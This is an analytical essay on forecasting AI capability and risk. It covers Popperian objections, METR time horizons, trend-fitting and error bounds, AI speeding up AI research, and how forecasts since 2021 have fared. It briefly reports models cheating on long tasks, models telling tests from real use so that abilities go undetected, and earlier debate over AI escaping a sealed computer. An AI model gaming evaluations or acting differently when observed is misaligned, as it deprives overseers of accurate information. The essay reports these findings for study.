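*AI 2027* meets Masrani's standard better than its Popperian critics allow. It gives dates, and it has two endings that depend on whether the leading developer slows down. It is still much too detailed to come true as written, but people can check many of its steps as the dates pass. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), Kokotajlo wrote a similar scenario in 2021 and got most of it right, although some dates were off. One good scenario could be luck, but anyone who holds that forecasting AI is logically impossible has to explain it that way.

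Deutsch seems willing to make exceptions. He told Walker he was impressed by *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that argued the Soviet state would collapse around that date. Critics at the time called the book arrogant, and Deutsch reckons it was about five years out, but he defends it because the author explained why the system could not last. Since he defends a dated forecast, his objection must be to forecasts that lack good explanations. AI forecasters can try to meet that objection by explaining why a trend should continue and what would stop it.

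### Attackers and defenders adapt to each other

One argument that nobody can foresee the form of AI threats comes from Popper. Another is that attackers and defenders respond to each other and to forecasts. If a government announces that it expects attacks on hospitals and strengthens their networks, attackers may turn to water companies instead.

Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. The magazine Reboot, in *the future is constructed not predicted*, applies the point to *AI 2027*, a scenario written in the hope that it would not happen. Masrani replies that physicists face the same difficulty. Measuring a tyre's pressure lets out a little air, for example, and physicists use statistics to deal with such disturbances. The comparison holds for disturbances unrelated to the forecast, but not for adversaries who respond to it. A hacker who learns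 where the defenders are looking has every reason to attack elsewhere.

A simple game shows how much of a forecast survives. Suppose an attacker can hit one of two targets, a hospital network where a break-in costs 10 units or a water company where it costs 5. The defender has one response team, which can fully protect either target but not both, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Any fixed plan is a bad one, because the attacker will learn it and hit the other target. So the defender should choose at random, protecting the hospital with probability *q*. The attacker can then expect to do this much damage:

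- at the hospital: 10(1 − *q*)
- at the water company: 5*q*

If the expected damage differs between targets, the attacker will pick the one where it is larger, so the defender does best by making the damage equal across targets. This happens when *q* = 2/3, and the expected damage is then about 3.3 units at any target. Because each side adapts to the other, neither can predict the other's next move, but the defender can still predict and limit the average loss.

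The calculation assumes that the defender knows the targets, the damage and what the response team can do. If AI lets the attacker hit both targets at once, or a third that nobody had listed, the limit no longer holds. A forecast of AI capability is useful here because it can show the defender that such changes are possible.

Defenders adapt too, which makes forecasts of damage less certain than forecasts of attackers' abilities. Deutsch argues that although a few people might work on destroying civilisation, many more could work on countermeasures. But he thinks society is doing too little about artificial pandemics, for example. His argument therefore supports funding defences in advance, which still requires deciding which ones to fund.

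### Harm depends on how society uses a technology

A third reason for the claim is that the harm a technology does depends on how people use it and react to it. Deutsch's forecaster of 1900 made his second mistake because he knew about the reactor but not about the politics.

The LessWrong post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes similar mistakes in forecasts of Covid-19 and AI. Its author had expected lockdowns to make a larger difference between countries than they did. Many people stayed at home even without a lockdown, because they read about crowded hospitals and knew people who had caught the virus. People concerned about AI's risks spent years discussing whether a very capable system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Few considered that companies would connect their systems to the internet themselves because customers would pay for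 it.

In both cases the forecasters thought hard about one quantity but too little about how people would respond as it changed. As a result, they predicted inconsistent futures, such as a city with overflowing hospitals where everyone still goes out to restaurants. The author suggests checking forecasts for such inconsistencies, and thinks that detailed scenarios make them easier to spot. This counts in favour of *AI 2027*, whether or not its dates are right.

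The author also believes that people could have foreseen these developments, but admits that this may be hindsight. At least in the case of AI, some people did. One commenter pointed to a 2015 paper by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which discussed the financial incentives to deploy ever more capable systems. Such incentives were old and well understood, but it was hard to notice that they mattered more than the technical question of escape.

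Threats often do less harm than forecasters fear because people react to them. Another commenter uses "sleepwalk bias" for the habit of assuming that people won't respond to a disaster. If a forecast of AI-aided hacking assumes that no bank or hospital will change its behaviour after the first large attack, it probably overstates the later damage, though it could still be right about the first attack.

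### How much each ground hides

The three grounds for this argument differ in what they imply people cannot foresee. The table compares them at three levels of detail in the description of a threat.

| Ground | Kind of harm | Mechanism | Particulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Hidden only when a discovery makes a new kind possible, as nuclear physics did | Hidden when it needs a technique nobody has found | Hidden when they depend on the technique |
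| Adaptation | Mostly visible, since attackers still want money, secrets or disruption | Partly hidden, since attackers change methods as defenders block the old ones | Hidden, since attackers gain from surprise |
| Social use | Sometimes hidden, since mass use can create new harms, as cars did with air pollution | Often hidden, as when companies put AI online themselves | Size hidden, since it depends on how people react |

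Sceptics are right fairly often that the mechanism of a future threat cannot be foreseen, so officials should be wary of a safeguard that works against only one method of attack. The sceptics' argument is weakest for kinds of harm that already exist. Criminals broke into hospital networks before they had AI, and we don't need to predict a discovery to expect that better tools will help them do it again.

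Carpenter and colleagues raised the more serious problem that analysts may miss whole kinds of harm. Popper's argument shows that such surprises are possible, but only the record of past forecasts can help show how common they are.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, think the sceptics should look for predictability in the outcome rather than the path to it. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that the story in the book is not a prediction. Each step may be plausible, but a story with many steps is unlikely to come true as told. If ten steps each have an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. They call questions about the path "hard calls", but think the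 outcome can still be an easy call when many different paths lead to it.

Some outcomes can be predicted even when the details cannot. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within an hour. An amateur playing a top chess program cannot predict its moves, but can be confident of losing. If AI risk is similar, not knowing how a disaster would happen is no reason to think it unlikely, because blocking one path to disaster leaves the others open.

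These examples are persuasive because people have independent evidence about how each process ends. Physicists have measured half-lives, and the chess program has beaten everyone. The chess comparison also relies on the disputed assumptions that humans and AI systems will be opponents in a single contest, that the AI systems will be on the same side, and that they will want to win. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a paper that applies Popper's critique to predictions of superintelligent machines, places such claims on the border between "technological prediction" and "prophecy". The machines would be a product of human ingenuity, which people can partly foresee, but they would also exceed human understanding.

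Critics also object that real knowledge of an endpoint usually brings some knowledge of the stages before it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. A climate scientist who can project the climate of 2100 can also project the climate of 2040, though not next week's weather. An epidemiologist who expected Covid-19 to infect millions within five months also had a figure for the second month. So people who are confident that AI will end in catastrophe should be able to say what their theory implies about AI systems in the next few years, and how those implications differ from what other people expect.

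People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. A chemist, for example, often knows which stable compounds a reaction will leave behind but can't describe the short-lived ones that form along the way. Similarly, a theory of AI risk could be correct even if its distinctive warning signs appeared only once it was too late to respond. But chemists can repeat a reaction, and nobody can repeat the arrival of superhuman AI. If a theory implies nothing that people can check beforehand, a government can't distinguish it from a mistaken theory that also predicts catastrophe.

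A prediction of what AI will eventually be able to do is also of limited use for planning if it doesn't include a date. If a safeguard for hospital networks takes three years to build, a government that is sure AI will eventually be able to break into any of those networks still does not know whether to start building now or in ten years.

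## How trends are turned into bounds on future capability

Forecasters who want to estimate when AI will gain an ability usually start from a measured trend. They choose a measure, fit a growth rate to its past values, project that rate forward and widen the range as they look further ahead. The calculation is easy, but every step involves choices, so two careful forecasters can reach dates years apart.

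### Choosing a measure

Most AI tests are useful for tracking progress only briefly. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum, after which the test can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Researchers call such a test saturated. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a longer-lasting measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Because it grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, quick questions and day-long programming projects fit on one scale. METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers measure it, using more than a hundred software tasks:

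1. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed.
2. They give a model the same tasks, six times each, along with software that lets it use tools.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and find the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

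*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. A time horizon therefore means little without its success rate. A criminal who can attack a thousand networks might be satisfied with 50%, but a hospital that relies on a model to defend its own network would want something closer to 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

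A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably work. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third and failed on every attempt at another third, so trying again would have helped only with the rest.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. If he is right, nobody can show that going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from ten to twenty, and the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" partly reflects the choice of scale. This is a good reason to distrust claims about the speed of AI progress in general, but it matters less to an official who wants to know when models will be able to complete a particular simulated attack. A regular trend can help predict that date even if its units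 have no deeper meaning.

### Fitting a growth rate

If the time horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR also said in the original report that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Over 24 months, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubled every four months.

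The answer also depends on which tasks researchers use. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to 21 hours at the older estimate and 48 at the newer one. The statistical error ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the new tasks didn't prove the old figure wrong. But a forecaster who had used only one set of tasks would not have known how much the forecast depended on that choice.

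According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data as of October 2026 showed time horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The highest measured horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

The forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. A hyperbola rises to infinity by a definite date. For example, if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, but a hyperbola and an exponential can look alike for years before they diverge.

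METR also rejects the S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. METR's data show no sign of levelling off, and when researchers fit an S-curve using data from only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. So they can't use the trend to predict where progress will stop, even if it is certain to stop somewhere.

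### How fast the range should widen

Even when the average growth rate stays the same, forecasts get less reliable with distance. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much less in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They studied 53 technologies, including solar panels and computer memory, whose costs had tended to fall exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates that average from *m* past yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. Leaving out a correction described below, the typical error is about

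*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock.

Under the square root, the *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate like the steps of a random walk. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated average growth rate. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the same error recurs every year, so after *τ* years it contributes a variance of *τ*²*K*²/*m*. This term is large when the record is short. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of *K*.

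| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 6 years | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. Across very different technologies, the spread of the errors roughly matched the theory once they corrected for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. This correction makes the expected errors larger than the simple formula implies.

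Nobody knows whether AI time horizons behave like the cost of solar panels, but the formula can still be used to build a range. Suppose the record covers six years, the horizon doubles every seven months, and a typical yearly shock is half a doubling (an invented figure). The typical error in a forecast two years ahead is then about 0.8 of a doubling. Allowing for twice that error in each direction around the central forecast of 11 hours gives a range of roughly 3.5 to 33 hours.

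A four-month doubling time gives 64 hours, which is well outside that range. The formula accounts for noise around a stable growth rate and for uncertainty in estimating that rate from a short record. It doesn't account for changes in the rate itself, so a forecaster who thinks a change is likely has to widen the range by judgement.

### What limits the inputs

The curve doesn't show where it will level off, so forecasters look for limits in the resources that AI development uses. Developers need chips, electricity to run them, training data and money, none of which can grow exponentially forever.

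Available money limits how long spending on AI can keep growing at its current rate, but that limit rises as AI companies sell more. If developing a leading system costs $500 million and the cost triples every year, it will pass $1 trillion in seven years. No company could pay that out of today's revenue, so either spending growth will slow or revenue will have to grow very fast. So far, revenue has grown very fast. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of about eightfold in the part of 2026 covered by Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

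Electricity and chips are harder to buy quickly because power stations and chip factories take years to build. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. They found that electricity and chip production would be tighter constraints than data. These limits still left room for several more years of rapid growth.

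Data limits progress more in some fields than in others. A model can practise programming and mathematics on problems that a computer marks automatically, so developers don't need people to write every example. They have no such shortcut for work that is difficult to mark. Bengio and colleagues think shortages of data or energy could plausibly slow progress before 2030, but they consider it equally plausible that progress will continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

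The bounds are wide partly because developers also learn to do more with the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues can't rule out efficiency gains anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year. Over four years, a gain of 2 times a year multiplies the effect of a given amount of computing power by 16, and 6 times a year multiplies it by about 1,300. Even if a government knew exactly how many chips would exist in 2030, its estimate of what developers could do with them would still be uncertain by a factor of about 80.

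Limits on inputs are most useful for excluding extreme forecasts, such as one that requires more electricity than the world will be able to generate. They help much less in predicting whether a particular ability will arrive in two years or five.

### Where the bounds break

METR's time horizon has stayed useful for longer than most measures, but it too is nearing the limit of what it can measure. According to METR (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the larger set contains few that the latest models can't do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that completes almost every task in the set might have a true horizon of 20 hours or 200. A result of "at least 16 hours" therefore provides a usable lower bound but no upper bound.

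Cheating distorts the same readings in the opposite direction. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate, meaning the model got the score without doing the work. So the data are worst for these long tasks, which matter most for forecasting future models.

A test can also miss abilities because testers didn't try hard enough to bring them out, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. METR's staff try several software set-ups on a small group of tasks and fix avoidable failures before the real test. Without this preparation, a model could look much weaker than it is. Models may also behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

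Outsiders also see only some of the models that exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, whereas failing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Lower bounds on AI capability are therefore much more reliable than upper bounds, but a government that needs three years to build a safeguard depends mostly on the upper bound.

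Growth rates also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. It tested each curve by fitting it to earlier data and checking its errors over the following six months. Three of the measures, including METR's horizon, had clearly sped up since 2023. Two separate exponential trends described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The growth rate for reasoning models was two to three times as high. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

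The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on these conditions, although the record before reasoning models is also too short to reliably show a change in the trend. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, so a forecaster should be wary of applying the faster rate to other areas, such as persuasion or laboratory work.

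A faster rate might not last either. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month doubling time, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, the amount used for it can't grow much faster than the total.

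### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also accelerate further, because AI models now help build their successors. If better models speed up this work, a curve fitted to the years when people did nearly all of it will be too low. Sarma and colleagues consider the size of this speed-up the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, from an index that combines many tests, as a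 1.9-fold speedup in progress (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's judgement is more credible because it took no payment from Anthropic, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

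Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the research are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

Both findings could be correct, since they concern different companies. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, guessed that Google DeepMind was getting much less of a speed-up than Anthropic because its models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents. METR's own estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, as one would expect if only some developers were accelerating. But METR says the lower figure could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

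AI can also help individual researchers a great deal without speeding up overall progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and working faster doesn't give researchers more chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall speed-up to the boost that researchers must be getting. Suppose growth in computing power and growth in efficiency each contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, efficiency must improve three times as fast to contribute the other three. Efficiency gains depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally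 and only labour gets a boost, that boost must be ninefold (three squared).

Cotra puts this figure at between four and nine, then raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. But METR (2026) guessed in a July note that a boost of about 3.5 times would be enough to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR, though not on the Anthropic assessment, so even people with similar information disagree by a factor of about three on how much a boost to researchers speeds up progress.

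If the time horizon doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven, it would grow from one hour to about 116 hours in two years, rather than to 11. This assumes the speed-up stays at a factor of two. If each generation of models speeds up research more than the last, Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

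She calls the extrapolation naive because the feedback could weaken, for instance if a shortage of chips delays experiments or new ideas become much harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated progress, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning version of that threshold by July.

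A forecaster in December 2026 can reasonably keep the long-run trend as a low estimate of future ability, since progress would have to slow markedly to fall below it. It is no longer a safe upper bound. To set one, she should at least calculate what happens if the recent rate doubles, and revisit the bound whenever new evidence about AI research comes in, because a bound that holds for six months might not hold for three years.

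### From tasks to harm

Even a correct bound covers only performance on tasks like those in the test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share METR's graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself warns against that reading. An eight-hour horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do in eight hours, which is less than an experienced employee would do. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole.

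A high score on a hacking test also doesn't show that a hospital will be hacked. A bound on ability is more useful for ruling out a harm than for predicting one. If models fail at tasks that an attack requires, and the testers tried hard enough to find the ability, then the models can't carry out the attack alone. If the models succeed, the forecaster still has to judge who will use them and how good hospitals' defences will be by then.

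## How forecasts of AI capability have fared since 2021

Since 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though the record is short. The main exceptions are the heads of AI companies and the scenario *AI 2027*, whose dates have tended to be too early.

### Two early underestimates

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on several AI tests. One test was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best models at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

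A much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The organisers put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics, and the others were experts in the relevant fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion and were rewarded for accuracy and for written arguments that improved others' forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

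By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
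| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over many questions, well-calibrated forecasters should give an average chance of about 50% to AI doing at least as well as it did. Both groups were far below that. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

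The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, just enough to justify a safeguard with a threshold of 2%. At a threshold of 5%, the experts' forecast would have justified the safeguard but the superforecasters' would not.

Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but they lost that advantage overall partly because they were further off on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters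 and 0.60 million for experts.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This makes it harder to credit their accuracy on AI to a better understanding of it, since specialists may just expect more of the technology they work on.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. A no-change rule does well on such questions, as Gilbert's rule of never forecasting a tornado did. The success of trend extrapolation is more useful to an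 official, who could have matched the group's forecasts by extending current trends in a spreadsheet.

Some of the error in the AI forecasts probably came from underestimating inputs such as spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' range for yearly growth in spending on AI development was about 6 to 11%, while Epoch AI's was 34 to 91%. Over three years, spending rises by a factor of 1.4 at 11% a year and by a factor of 7 at 91%. In 2022 the forecasters expected an unusually fast trend to slow down, even though inputs are supposed to be the easy part of AI forecasting.

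### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

People who forecast AI progress after ChatGPT could learn from these misses, and some did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and worked in or near AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

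| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72% before some forecasters answered. Still, the median forecast was nearly exact on two tests and a little too high on SWE-bench.

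The largest forecasting error was on hacking. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and suggested two explanations. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others misjudged companies' behaviour rather than AI, thinking that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its models would rise during 2025. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a non-expert meaningful help with such weapons. Respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion,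 but it reached $30.4 billion.

Most of these respondents had found the survey through a newsletter about AI, so they were not typical. A broader group takes part in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Besides experts, the panel includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses forecasts by 339 experts and finds that nearly all fall far short of the predictions of AI company heads. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers as groups, although individuals within each group disagreed widely.

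Many of the panel's early forecasts have already proved too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several of them with what happened. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, yet the best score was already 94% in September 2026.

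One widely quoted LEAP result shows how easily people can misread such surveys. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would pick it without thinking it had a 23% chance of being true. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

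### The missed date in mathematics

The most striking underestimate concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences, when AI would solve an open problem of that kind. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, on the equations that describe fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years.

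The LEAP experts had been closer. In the summer of 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist with it, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The fact that it happened early does not count against a forecast of 60%. But forecasters did not expect the result even shortly before it happened. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027.

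Todd says he expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That expectation was reasonable, and many AI sceptics relied on it too. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. But so many people make predictions about AI that one correct prediction is weak evidence of a reliable method.

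### Forecasts that were too fast

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, graded its quantitative predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. By July, they had revised the estimate to about 75% using more data.

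The grade depends on the averaging method. Although they were grading their own predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the less flattering method, averaging first within categories such as revenue or coding ability. If they had averaged all the individual predictions directly, the February figure would have been 75%, or 84% using the median. They also disclosed an error in a time-horizon graph published with the scenario. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace on the corrected one.

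AI companies' revenue grew faster than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the scenario, which had a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.

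The scenario placed superhuman AI about 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At a steady 75% of the scenario's pace, those 32 months become 43, which moves the date to late 2028. At 65%, it moves to about May 2029. These grades cover only the scenario's early and more ordinary steps, and nobody can yet grade its claims about superintelligence. But on the steps that people can check, a government that had planned for the scenario's dates would have prepared somewhat early, while one that had planned for the researchers' date in mathematics would have been 28 years late, if the fluid-flow result holds.

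Heads of AI companies have missed more dramatically. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts that as a miss, along with a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and only one, Olympiad gold in 2025, had come true. That is a poor score, but the site collects the most prominent predictions, which are usually the most extreme.

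Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. He thinks someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd has some stake in this ranking because he argued in March 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, but he also reports that his own forecasts were mostly too low.

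Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

### Can anyone correct for the error?

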